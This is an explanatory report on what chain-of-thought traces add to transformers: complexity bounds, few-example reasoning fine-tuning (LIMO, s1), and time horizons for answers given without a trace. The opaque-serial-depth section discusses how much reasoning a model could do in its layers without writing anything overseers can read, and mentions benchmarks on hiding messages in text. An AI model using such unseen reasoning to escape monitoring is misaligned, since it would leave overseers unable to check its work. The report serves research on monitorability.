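A transformer that answers at once stays within TC0 because its number of layers is fixed. A shallow circuit can compute each part of a layer, and joining these circuits gives a total depth that doesn't grow with the input. The argument assumes that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, typically a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Li and colleagues show that if the number of bits is constant, the transformer falls into a smaller class, AC0, which lacks majority gates. On long enough inputs, such a model could not tell whether a string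 contains an odd number of ones.

### How the gain depends on the length of the trace

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) work out how much expressive power a transformer gains from a given number of written steps, where the number of steps is a function of the input length n.

| Steps written | Rough number for n = 1,000 | What some transformer can then solve |
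|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Logarithmic in n | 10 | At most, problems that need only logarithmic memory |
| Linear in n | 1,000 | Everything a finite-state machine can do, and somewhat more |
| Polynomial in n | 1,000,000 if n² | Exactly the problems in P |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. The numbers in the table ignore constant factors, so they show only how the requirements grow.

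Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. Li and colleagues prove a tighter limit: a transformer that takes this many steps remains in TC0. Their argument shows why very short traces add so little. A trace of ten yes-or-no tokens has 1,024 possible versions, and a shallow circuit can check them all at once and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. Each further token doubles the number of versions, so the circuit soon becomes too large for this to work.

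For longer traces, Merrill and Sabharwal construct weights with which a transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, at a rate of one token per machine step. Each token records the machine's new state, what it wrote on its tape and which way it moved. The transformer finds what is on the tape at the machine's current position by looking back to the last step the machine took there. Conversely, roughly n² + t² steps are enough for an ordinary computer to simulate a transformer that reads n tokens and writes t, because each pass looks back over all the earlier tokens. Together, the two constructions show that transformers with traces of polynomial length can solve exactly the problems in P.

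The first construction assumes an idealised network, in which each attention head divides its attention equally among certain positions and ignores the rest, and the normalisation is slightly more general than usual. The upper limits hold with or without these two assumptions, though they still require limited precision.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result through circuits. A transformer of fixed depth that writes T tokens can compute whatever a circuit of T gates can, with each token giving the value of one gate. Their construction stores the circuit's wiring in the position encodings, the vectors that mark each token's position. It also allows different weights for each input length. The weights therefore contain the method of solution from the start, and the trace only provides room to carry it out.

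### Composing permutations of five objects

Suppose you have five objects in a row and a long list of instructions for rearranging them. The instruction 2 3 1 5 4 means that the object now in second place moves to first, the one in third place moves to second, and so on. The task is to find the final order.

With one written step per instruction, the task is easy. Starting from A B C D E,

- 2 3 1 5 4 gives B C A E D;
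- 2 1 3 4 5 gives C B A E D;
- 1 3 4 5 2 gives C A E D B.

Each step requires only the previous row and the next instruction. There are 120 possible rows and 120 possible instructions, so a table of 14,400 entries covers every case. A list of 1,000 instructions takes 1,000 steps, each no harder than the first.

A model that has to answer immediately can't follow the list in order, because it would run out of layers. But it can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, because two successive rearrangements amount to one. A list of 1,000 instructions becomes 500, then 250, and after ten rounds one remains. A million instructions would need 20 rounds. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, while the number of layers stays fixed.

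Some similar tasks have a better shortcut. A model can add a thousand numbers modulo 7 with a fixed number of layers, by computing the total all at once and then taking the remainder. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) traces the difference to a property that algebraists call solvability. Roughly, the rearrangements of up to four objects break down into simpler operations that work like addition, but those of five do not. A theorem that David Barrington proved in 1986 implies that the five-object problem is as hard as any in a class called NC1, whose circuits may grow deeper with the logarithm of the input length. So unless TC0 and NC1 are the same class, no transformer of fixed depth and limited precision can solve the five-object problem in a single pass at every length.

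Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on this task from random initial weights. Without a trace, the models identified the object in a given place about 20% of the time, no better than guessing among the five. With a trace that listed the successive rows, even shallow models did well. To test whether the trace helped only by giving the models more to learn from, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate rows at earlier positions in the input. These models received the same information but still had to answer without writing a trace, and they mostly stayed at about 20% too.

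The formal limit applies as lists grow without end, and a model of ordinary depth may be far from reaching it. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), for any given finite-state task, some transformer with d layers can handle inputs of up to 2^((d−9)/4) symbols. If each instruction counts as one symbol, 49 layers are enough for 1,024 instructions, and 61 layers for 8,192. If a 61-layer model fails to combine 50 instructions at once, the cause is probably its weights, which training might improve, rather than the limit of its architecture.

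*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves a limit that needs no assumption about complexity classes. In its task, the prompt describes L functions and the model must apply them one after another. A model with L layers can do this only if its width grows as a power of the input length, whereas one more layer makes the task exponentially easier. But the proof applies only to enormous inputs. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) gives the condition as

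H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where H is the number of attention heads, d the dimension of each head and p the precision in bits. For two layers the exponent is 1/256. A tiny two-layer model with 8 heads of dimension 64 and 16-bit numbers has a product of 8,192, so the proof covers it only when the prompt is at least 8,192²⁵⁶, or about 10¹⁰⁰², tokens long. Whether limits of this kind matter for ordinary benchmarks, whose prompts run to a few thousand tokens at most, is a question for experiments on what models can do without a trace.

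### The same limits before and after training

Reasoning training changes a model's weights but not its number of layers. A limit that holds for all models of a given depth, whatever their weights, therefore applies equally to the immediate answers of the base model and the reasoning-trained model. *Ceiling of a Task* reports an experiment consistent with this. Small transformers, some trained with RL and some without, solved problems like the permutation task perfectly at every input length when they could write a trace. When the researchers erased the trace, accuracy fell to chance with or without RL.

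Extra tokens give the base model the same additional room for computation as the trained one. In the first section's table of four scores, the theorems concern the difference between the columns, which are token budgets, but not the difference between the rows, which are the weights before and after training.

Suppose models must say which of five objects ends up first after a list of permutations too long for any model of the given depth to handle in one pass. If a short budget allows only an immediate answer, both models guess and score 20% (A and C). If the reasoning-trained model scores 100% with a long trace, the default gain is 80 percentage points, none of which appears at the short budget. If the base model also scores 100% when made to write out each row, all 80 points come from the longer budget. If it loses track of the rows and still scores 20%, all 80 come from the interaction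 between training and budget. Both outcomes are consistent with every theorem above.

This weakens an argument that each side might draw from the theory. The base model's inability to solve problems outside TC0 doesn't show that training creates the capability, because that limit applies to short answers and the trained model has it too. The base model does have the power of P when given enough tokens, but this doesn't show that training elicits the capability, since the power comes from the architecture and even an untrained network has it.

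### Suitable weights and the base model's weights

Merrill and Sabharwal write that their positive results "do not directly imply transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively". Those results show only that suitable weights exist, and pretraining may have produced those weights, something close to them, or neither. The negative results do apply to learning, because if no weights solve a problem, no training method can find weights that do. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest studying whether fine-tuning, including RL, helps models use the power that a trace provides, which is close to this report's question.

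Two experiments address the question more directly, because they concern the weights of particular models. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini found a single system prompt (a standing instruction that the model reads before each input) with which Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001, its weights unchanged, correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a simple string-rewriting system. That system can imitate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) reports the same for an instruction-tuned Llama 4 model and a system with 1,857 rules. With such a prompt and no limit on how long they continue, these models can in principle carry out any computation.

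So at least some models can use written steps without further training for the purpose. But the experimenters supplied the procedure, and the model only had to apply one rule at a time. To solve a mathematics problem this way, someone would first have to write a program that solves it and encode that program in the input. The previous section suggested ranking interventions by how much information they give the model beyond room to work, and this one gives nearly all the information the task requires. If success with this much help were enough to show a capability, both models could already solve every problem that any computer can solve, including those for which nobody has yet found a program. Reasoning-trained models seem to be better at choosing the next step when no one has told them what it is, and the universality results are not evidence about that ability.

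### One long trace against many short ones

With the same amount of computation, an evaluator can let the base model write one long trace or many short ones. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two can differ enormously in what they achieve.

Their task uses a graph, a set of points with links between some of them. The model receives a starting point and two possible destinations, exactly one of which can be reached by following links, and must identify that one. A single trace of polynomial length is enough, because the model can explore the graph step by step. Suppose the model instead writes many traces, each no longer than some constant, and takes a majority vote. Each trace stays within TC0, and so does the whole procedure, because TC0 includes the majority gate that computes the vote. If reachability lies outside TC0, as most theorists believe,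 then even a polynomial number of such traces does hardly better than chance.

This result concerns only traces of constant length. For longer ones, Mirtaheri and colleagues replace the transformer with a simplified explorer, which begins at the starting point and can ask only for the neighbours of points it has already found. They place it in a graph with a series of d junctions. At each junction a short path of length l and a long path of length 2l both lead to the next, and the explorer can't tell which is which. For any δ between 0 and 1,

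- with (1 + δ) · 2ld queries, some explorer succeeds with probability at least 1 − exp(−dδ²/2);
- with (1 − δ) · 1.5ld queries or fewer, every explorer succeeds with probability at most ½ + exp(−0.75dδ²).

When d = 400, l = 10 and δ = 0.2, an explorer can succeed more than 99.9% of the time with 9,600 queries, but with 4,800 its advantage over a coin toss is at most about six in a million. A majority vote would need more than a billion independent 4,800-query runs to be right even two-thirds of the time. If a checker could recognise a complete route, one run that found a route would be enough, but it would still take at least 80,000 runs on average to get one.

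The exponential gap is a theorem about these explorers. Mirtaheri and colleagues give what they call heuristic reasons to expect that transformers explore graphs in much the same way. A model that could see several links ahead in one pass would do better than the explorer. The gap also doesn't apply to every kind of problem. Some problems need little serial work, and for those, many short attempts may be as good as one long trace.

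The result still matters for matched-budget comparisons. Suppose a reasoning-trained model solves a problem in one long trace, while the base model fails in short attempts of the same total length. The base model may have failed because none of its attempts was long, in which case the failure is little evidence about its weights. Success with short attempts would be good evidence that the base model needed no new capability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it did, especially on problems that seem to need many dependent steps. A fair test on those problems also gives the base model one long trace, although parallel samples are easier to run.

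### Opaque serial depth

TC0 and P describe how computational requirements grow with input size, but they don't give a figure for a particular model. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind provide one in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). They want to know how much reasoning a model could do without writing any of it in text that a person or another model might check. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations between two points that people can interpret, such as one written token and the next.

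To make this exact, they consider all circuits of reasonable size that compute the same function as the network and take the smallest depth among them. Each gate may combine two numbers or transform one. Adding n numbers then takes about log₂ n steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs. Finding the best circuit is generally intractable, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound. For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, with 27 billion parameters, the bound is

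11,322 + 20 · log₂ T,

where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps, less than 0.2%. The figure is much larger than the number of layers because each layer contains many elementary operations, and it limits what the model could do in one pass without showing that the model makes full use of it.

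Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has published its own version of the measure. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, lay down a rule for which points count as interpretable. The model must have learned in pretraining to produce human-understandable material at that point. Later changes must not add new kinds of output there or make the model treat its tokens as some other kind of data. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

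L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the width, S the length of the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers and a width of 8,192, this gives 4,680 for a text of 512 tokens and 5,160 for one of 131,072. The trace can be as long as the context allows, and the depth of the whole run is still that of a single pass, because every written token starts the count again.

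By definition, prompting and ordinary post-training, such as distillation and RL, leave this depth unchanged, even if the trace becomes hard to read. Sheffield and colleagues defined it so that a developer could calculate it before training begins. A base model and the reasoning model trained from it therefore have the same depth, so the measure can't detect what the training added. Training can even teach a model to do in one pass what it used to write out in several steps, which may improve its short answers a good deal, without changing the depth. The depth describes how much serial computation is available for an immediate answer, but it doesn't measure how well either model uses it.

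Other architectures feed the network's internal vectors back into it in place of written tokens, or run the same layers several times in a loop. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, show that such a network can evaluate a circuit one level at a time, handling all the gates on a level together, whereas a written trace may need a token for each gate. In the permutation task, ten levels would be enough for 1,000 instructions, compared with 1,000 steps in a written trace. A reader would not see this additional serial work, so opaque serial depth would rise.

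Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has made such a change. After press reports that OpenAI was testing looped layers, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said in September 2026 that the computation graphs of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, were within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth (凤凰网, *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议*, 2026, in Chinese). Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. If so, better immediate answers from one of these models to the next might come from additional layers of computation rather than from reasoning training.

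## How few training examples unlock long reasoning

Complexity theory shows that a transformer with the right weights can make good use of a long trace, but it doesn't show how close a pretrained model is to having those weights. One rough measure is the number of worked solutions needed to train the model to that point. In early 2025, two groups reported that a thousand or fewer could make an ordinary model perform strongly on school mathematics contests. Much of the current belief that training elicits reasoning comes from those results.

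### A thousand examples or fewer

Both groups started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained to follow instructions. Ye and colleagues published LIMO in February 2025 and revised it in July with new training data. The scores here come from the first version unless the revision is named. Ye and colleagues chose their 817 problems from a pool of tens of millions by discarding those that a small mathematics model solved in a few attempts, then those that the best reasoning models solved too often. They started with official solutions and added others, some written by reasoning models. The trained model scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH, a larger collection of competition problems of mixed difficulty.

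The abstract compares these scores with 6.5% and 59.2% for earlier fine-tuned models. Those lower scores came from training the same starting model on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection. The starting model scored 16.5% and 79.4% without further training, so the NuminaMath solutions had made it worse. Training on the 817 examples raised the starting model's scores by about 41 points on AIME and 15 on MATH.

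*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) appeared a few days before LIMO and reported a similar experiment with 1,000 examples. The researchers collected 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write a reasoning trace for each. They then removed questions that the starting model or a smaller relative could already answer, and sampled from the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring longer traces. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024, and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

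The two groups' scores for the same untrained model differ by ten points. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 points, and small differences in score mean little.

Muennighoff and colleagues also introduced budget forcing, which controls the length of a trace while the model is writing it. To cut a trace short, they insert the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model gives its best answer so far. To extend a trace, they block that marker and add the word "Wait" instead. In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop. After "Wait" is added, it rereads the word and finds three.

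Blocking the ending four times raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. Beyond that the score levelled off, and too much blocking can send the model into repetitive loops. The added word seems to matter a little. When the researchers blocked the ending twice and added nothing, the AIME score stayed at 50.0% and the MATH score fell from 93.0% to 90.2%. When they added "Wait" both times, the scores were 53.3% and 93.0%. These tests all used the model after its training on 1,000 traces, so they don't show how the same treatment would affect the starting model.

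### From little data to prior possession

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining on trillions of tokens had already exposed the model to a great deal of reasoning, so the ability was present and fine-tuning "just activates it". Ye and colleagues take much the same view. In March 2026, *Continually self-improving AI* still presented the s1 result as revealing that reasoning is "latent in pretrained weights". The argument is that a thousand worked solutions are far too few to teach competition mathematics, so a model that can do it after seeing them must have had the mathematics before.

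There is good evidence that the examples did not teach the newer model its mathematics. Ye and colleagues trained an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as the newer model, but its pretraining data were poorer, especially in mathematics and code. It reached only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH. If the examples had taught the mathematics, both models should have learned it.

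The examples don't need to be correct. An automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 training set. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested this on Olmo3-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model with no instruction training. They trained one copy on traces that ended in right answers and another on traces that ended in wrong ones. After 16 passes through the data, the copy trained on wrong answers scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 37.3% for the other copy, and 33.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 34.2%. A trace with a wrong answer can still contain many sound steps, and Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the traces with wrong answers may come from harder problems. Still, it seems unlikely that the model was learning its mathematics from them.

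So the model probably had most of the mathematical knowledge already, but that doesn't mean it could already solve the problems. A few hundred examples can't teach number theory, but they can teach a procedure that works on almost any problem. For example, putting an answer back into the equation to see if it holds takes one line to explain and helps with every equation. Ye and colleagues call their examples "cognitive templates". In their case study, the model trained on them stops to check a conversion of minutes into hours, while the starting model leaves a false statement uncorrected. By the test proposed earlier, which gives a system more room and changes nothing else, a model that has to learn to check its work lacked that skill as well as room.

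A small number of examples can also contain a lot of text. The 109 geometry questions in the s1 set come to 560,200 tokens, an average of more than 5,000 each. A thousand examples at that length would be about five million tokens, or roughly forty novels.

A small number of examples also doesn't imply little training. Kopiczko and colleagues held the number of weight updates at 51,200 and varied how often they repeated the examples. Olmo3-7B averaged 17.2% on two AIME exams and GPQA after one pass through 51,200 examples, and 38.4% after 128 passes through only 400. We therefore can't infer from the number of examples how far training moved the weights. Kopiczko and colleagues found no definite explanation for why repetition helped and pose it as an open problem.

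Among other things, repetition evidently taught the models to finish their answers. With a limit of 30,000 tokens, models that had seen each example once finished only 24% of their answers, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. An answer that is never finished scores nothing, but learning to manage a long trace has little to do with how much mathematics a model knows.

More data may still help. Muennighoff and colleagues found no substantial gain from training on all 59,000 examples, which gave 53.3% on AIME compared with 50.0% for their selected 1,000. But the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −13 to +20 points, so it doesn't rule out a large benefit. In the July revision of LIMO, the AIME score rose from 57.5% with 400 examples to 69.6% with 2,000.

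### Shorter solutions in the comparison

LIMO became famous because its 817 good examples seemed to beat 100,000 ordinary ones, by 57.1% to 6.5%. But the NuminaMath solutions are also much shorter than LIMO's. Ye and colleagues trained a third model on OpenThoughts-114k, a collection of long traces by DeepSeek's R1, which helps separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of their kind.

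| Training set | Examples | Kind of solution | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | – | 16.5% |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | Short | 6.5% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | Long | 50.2% |
| LIMO | 817 | Long, selected | 57.1% |

Replacing short solutions with about the same number of long ones raised the score by 44 points. Replacing those 114,000 long solutions with 817 selected ones raised it by another 7 points, or about two problems. Most of the gain therefore came with the switch from short to long solutions. The problems also differed between the sets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of solution length. Ye and colleagues attribute the lower scores of the two larger sets to poorly curated reasoning in one and unfocused problem selection in the other.

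Longer training solutions usually lead to longer answers. The research project Scale or Reason reports that reasoning traces are 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary instruction-training outputs. Ye and colleagues don't report a response length for the NuminaMath model, but in their experiment with graded solutions, described earlier, response lengths varied widely. If the NuminaMath model imitated its examples, it probably wrote a few hundred tokens where the LIMO model wrote thousands. In that case, the two models differed in both training data and inference compute, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributed.

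Muennighoff and colleagues gave their starting model extra computation by taking a majority vote over up to 64 separate attempts, but it still fell short of the trained model. As the previous section explained, this doesn't show how the starting model would have done with one long trace.

*OpenThoughts* (2025) varied the training traces themselves. One experiment removed the passages in which the model reconsiders its own work, and the paper concluded that self-reflection and long-form reasoning are essential. But removing those passages also cut the average trace from 11,600 tokens to 300, so the experiment didn't separate the effect of self-reflection from that of length. A second experiment kept the self-reflection and dropped traces above a chosen length. Models did better when the limit was higher, which suggests that self-reflection is not enough without length, although a lower limit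 also left fewer examples to train on.

*Aletheia* (2026) supports the same conclusion for models trained with RL to judge computer code. Among those with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, replacing short reasoning with the longer, reflective style changed scores by at most 2.4 points when traces were limited to about 4,000 tokens. The larger benefits came with a limit of 16,000 tokens, a bigger model, or both.

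There is also evidence that longer reasoning doesn't always produce better answers. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared traces from ten reasoning models and found that, for the same question, the shorter ones were more often right. Muennighoff and colleagues resampled their model's answers until the traces fitted under a length limit, and found that lower limits gave higher scores. They suspect that the model was often on the right track from the start in short traces, while long ones often contain mistakes and backtracking.

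That explanation seems plausible, but both findings compare traces from models that already reason at length. The s1 model needed an average of 655 tries per question to produce an AIME trace shorter than 3,500 tokens. We can infer little about whether 500 tokens would have been enough from the fact that 4,000 can be better than 8,000.

### What the teacher contributes

A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 1,000 questions but used R1 instead of Gemini to write the traces. The score on AIME 2024 rose from 50.0% to 56.7%. On AIME 2025, an exam held after the starting model's release, it rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or seven more problems out of 30. (LIMO's first version scored 44.6% on the same exam, according to Ye and colleagues.) If the examples only switch on an ability that is already complete, it is hard to see why it should matter so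 much which model wrote them.

*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) describes R1's traces for these questions as better than Gemini's but also significantly longer. The effects of the teacher's skill and the length of its traces are therefore as hard to separate here as the effects of data and computation were in LIMO.

In a more informative comparison, Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on mathematics traces from two teachers, one with 8 billion parameters and the other with 0.6 billion. With 200 examples and 32 passes, the model averaged 24.5% when trained on the larger teacher's traces and 21.6% when trained on the smaller one's. With 1,600 examples and 16 passes, it averaged 35.5% and 20.8%, respectively.

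With 200 examples, the student seems to learn from the traces mostly what even a tiny reasoning model can demonstrate, presumably how to work through a long solution. This is roughly what defenders of elicitation would predict. But with 1,600 examples, the student gained something that only the stronger teacher could provide. Since 1,600 examples is still a small set by the usual standards, "a few examples" can describe both cases.

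### Why larger models gain more

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, used far fewer examples, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Instruct models of several sizes on as few as 29 R1 traces. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered substantial reasoning performance. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models gained little or got worse, although they became better at predicting the tokens of traces they had not trained on. The researchers conclude that general reasoning may be "partially latent" in larger models.

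One objection is that a larger model has more weights to adjust and so can absorb more from the same lesson. To answer it, the researchers used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. At rank 1, the correction to each weight matrix W is the product of a single column b and a single row a:

W′ = W + ba.

With this restriction, training can adjust only 10,000 numbers in a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix instead of 25 million. The 32-billion-parameter model had roughly ten million trainable parameters in total, 0.03% of the usual number. It still improved substantially, even though it had far fewer trainable parameters than a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose weights can all be trained.

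The LoRA result is good evidence that the number of adjustable weights doesn't explain the difference. But a larger model could still learn more from each example because it starts with better internal representations. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that larger models need fewer examples to reach the same prediction error in pretraining, and something similar may hold for reasoning traces. The dependence on size could therefore mean either that the large model already had the parts of the skill and the small one lacked them, or that the large model learned the skill faster.

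Accuracy on each step matters more as traces get longer. In the earlier example of a 40-step solution, a model that got each step right 90% of the time almost always failed. At 98% per step, it would succeed in 45% of attempts. Two models could therefore learn the same lesson equally well but differ greatly in how much their scores improve. Similarly, the small models in the workshop study got better at predicting traces without solving more problems. Most tokens in a trace are routine, though, so a model can get better at predicting them and still miss the few steps that decide the answer.

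Small models also fail by repeating themselves. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* examined models trained on the two s1 data sets. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's long traces, repetition accounted for over 60% of the wrong responses. Such a model has learned to keep writing without learning to make progress, so its score may be a poor measure of the mathematics it knows.

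The 2026 results make the failure at 7 billion parameters look less like a fixed limit. Kopiczko and colleagues got large improvements from a few hundred examples in models of 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters, provided they repeated the examples often enough. The smallest, Qwen3-4B, averaged 29.1% after 8 passes but only 12.4% after 128, while Qwen3-8B peaked at 37.6% after 16. The smaller model memorised its examples faster, which does not fit the simple claim that larger models learn faster. But the researchers tuned the learning rate (the size of each update) separately for each model, so size may not explain the difference in speed.

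The model size at which long reasoning starts to help has also fallen over time. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) found that asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only models of around 100 billion parameters, while smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains. That paper tested prompting, not training, so the thresholds aren't directly comparable. But Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 differed just as sharply, even though they were the same size and trained on the same 817 examples. Model size may therefore matter partly because larger models usually retain more of their pretraining. If so, better pretraining data can partly make up for a smaller size.

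## What models can do when they must answer at once

Training on a small set of long solutions changes both a model's weights and the length of its answers. A fixed-budget comparison, which measures C − A in the table of four scores, removes the difference in length. The strictest version allows no reasoning, so the model must start its answer with the first token. Researchers have mostly run this test on successive commercial models, which differ in much more than reasoning training, and seldom on one model before and after that training.

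### Three minutes of human work

A benchmark score depends on how hard the questions are, so scores from different benchmarks are difficult to compare. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long people need to complete it. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The models in that study could write out their reasoning as they worked.

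*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, applied the same measure to immediate answers, given without chain of thought (CoT). They and their colleagues, including Ryan Greenblatt, published the full study, *Think Fast*, in June 2026. It extends Greenblatt's earlier research and covers 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, and 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety-related tasks such as hiding messages in text. Prompts written for each benchmark and restrictions on output format kept the models from reasoning before they answered.

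The human times are averages for people who have a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Some benchmarks came with such times, and the researchers ran small trials to get others. For the rest they relied on estimates by Claude Opus 4.7, which had seen examples of questions with human times. They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results, which we can write as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a),

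where t is the time people take over a question, h is the horizon, and a determines how steeply success falls as questions get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half.

GPT-5.5, among the best of the 14 models, had a horizon h of about three minutes. The horizon of the best models has doubled every 373 days since 2019. The estimate changed little when Ward and colleagues used only questions with measured human times or left out any single model.

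They also measured each question's difficulty in tokens, as the length of the shortest trace that led o3-mini, a small reasoning model, to a correct answer in eight attempts. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, meaning that it could answer at once about half of the questions for which o3-mini needed a trace of that length. So one model can sometimes do inside its layers the work that another has to write out.

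Both figures probably reflect some memory as well as reasoning. Some of the questions test recall, and a model that knows a fact can state it immediately, however long a person would take to work it out. But immediate answers may be unnatural for a model trained to reason first, so its scores may understate what it can do. Ward and colleagues therefore regard their horizons as lower bounds.

### Slower growth without a trace

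Time horizons on METR's software tasks have grown about twice as fast. Ward and colleagues cite a doubling time of 182 days, while the abstract of METR's paper gives about seven months. Over three years, a quantity that doubles every 373 days grows about 8-fold, and one that doubles every 182 days grows about 65-fold. According to Ward and colleagues, the two trends separate after GPT-4 because most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning rather than from more reasoning in a single pass. If so, most of those gains would disappear with only a short budget for written reasoning.

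This explanation is plausible, but the two doubling times are weak evidence for it. The 95% confidence interval for the slower one runs from 167 to 691 days, which includes the faster one, 182 days. The tasks also differ. METR attributes the growth in its horizons mainly to models being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning. A model working on a long software task can run a program, see it fail and try again, but a model that must answer a question immediately can't. Software horizons might therefore have grown faster even if written reasoning had improved no more than immediate answers. Testing the same models on the same questions, with and without a trace, would remove this problem.

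Even a clean result would not settle the main question, because "written reasoning" covers both B − A and the interaction, and a slow trend in immediate answers is consistent with any split between the two.

### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

The slow trend may also have ended. GPT-5.5's horizon was three minutes in April 2026, and a doubling time of 373 days would give about four minutes by September. That month, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up to *Think Fast*, tested OpenAI's new model on 37 of the earlier paper's benchmarks and put its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute measured 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The institute warned that its figure might be too high if Astra had been trained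 on the problems.

The team's estimate depends heavily on an assumption about tasks nobody ran. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and the set had too few long tasks to show where its success rate would drop. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fitted curve was nearly flat (a = 0.276). It gave a horizon of 2.5 hours but predicted 80% success only on tasks of about one minute. Because the curve is so flat, raising the success rate on tasks near that 2.5-hour length by five percentage points would roughly double the horizon.

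To get a usable figure, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This cut the estimated horizon from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. Removing the benchmarks on which Astra's scores hardly varied gave 9 minutes. One commenter objected that Astra might well succeed on some tasks of two to four hours, and preferred to say only that its horizon was probably above eight minutes. That seems fair. GPT-5.5's three-minute estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval of 0.84 to 62 minutes.

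The raw scores are better evidence of a large change. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average score was about 20 points higher. When answering immediately, Astra got 77% of competition mathematics problems right, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, Astra scored 92% and GPT-5.5 scored 28%.

A less formal test shows more directly how many linked steps Astra can take before it answers. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, with no reasoning tokens. One question asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The airport of a certain capital city is named after this inventor. Some versions of the question name the city, while others describe it through a chain of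 facts.

| How the question identifies the city | Astra correct | GPT-5.6 Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital furthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The later steps are the same in every version, so Astra's lower scores in the last rows are presumably due to the extra steps at the start. Subramani estimates that people who know the facts need less than two minutes for the questions Astra often fails, so a 30-minute horizon in mathematics doesn't extend to every kind of question. In the larger test, Astra's horizons on individual benchmarks ranged from 15 seconds, for a type of number puzzle, to 2.6 hours.

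None of this shows what reasoning training contributed. Subramani favours the explanation that Astra has looped layers, described earlier, which would give it several chances to look up a fact and use the result to look up another. But Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, treats this as a rumour. If it is right, two models that each write a single token may use very different amounts of serial computation. Giving two models the same token limit holds computation fixed only if they have the same architecture, as a base model and the model trained from it normally do.

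### An empty thinking block

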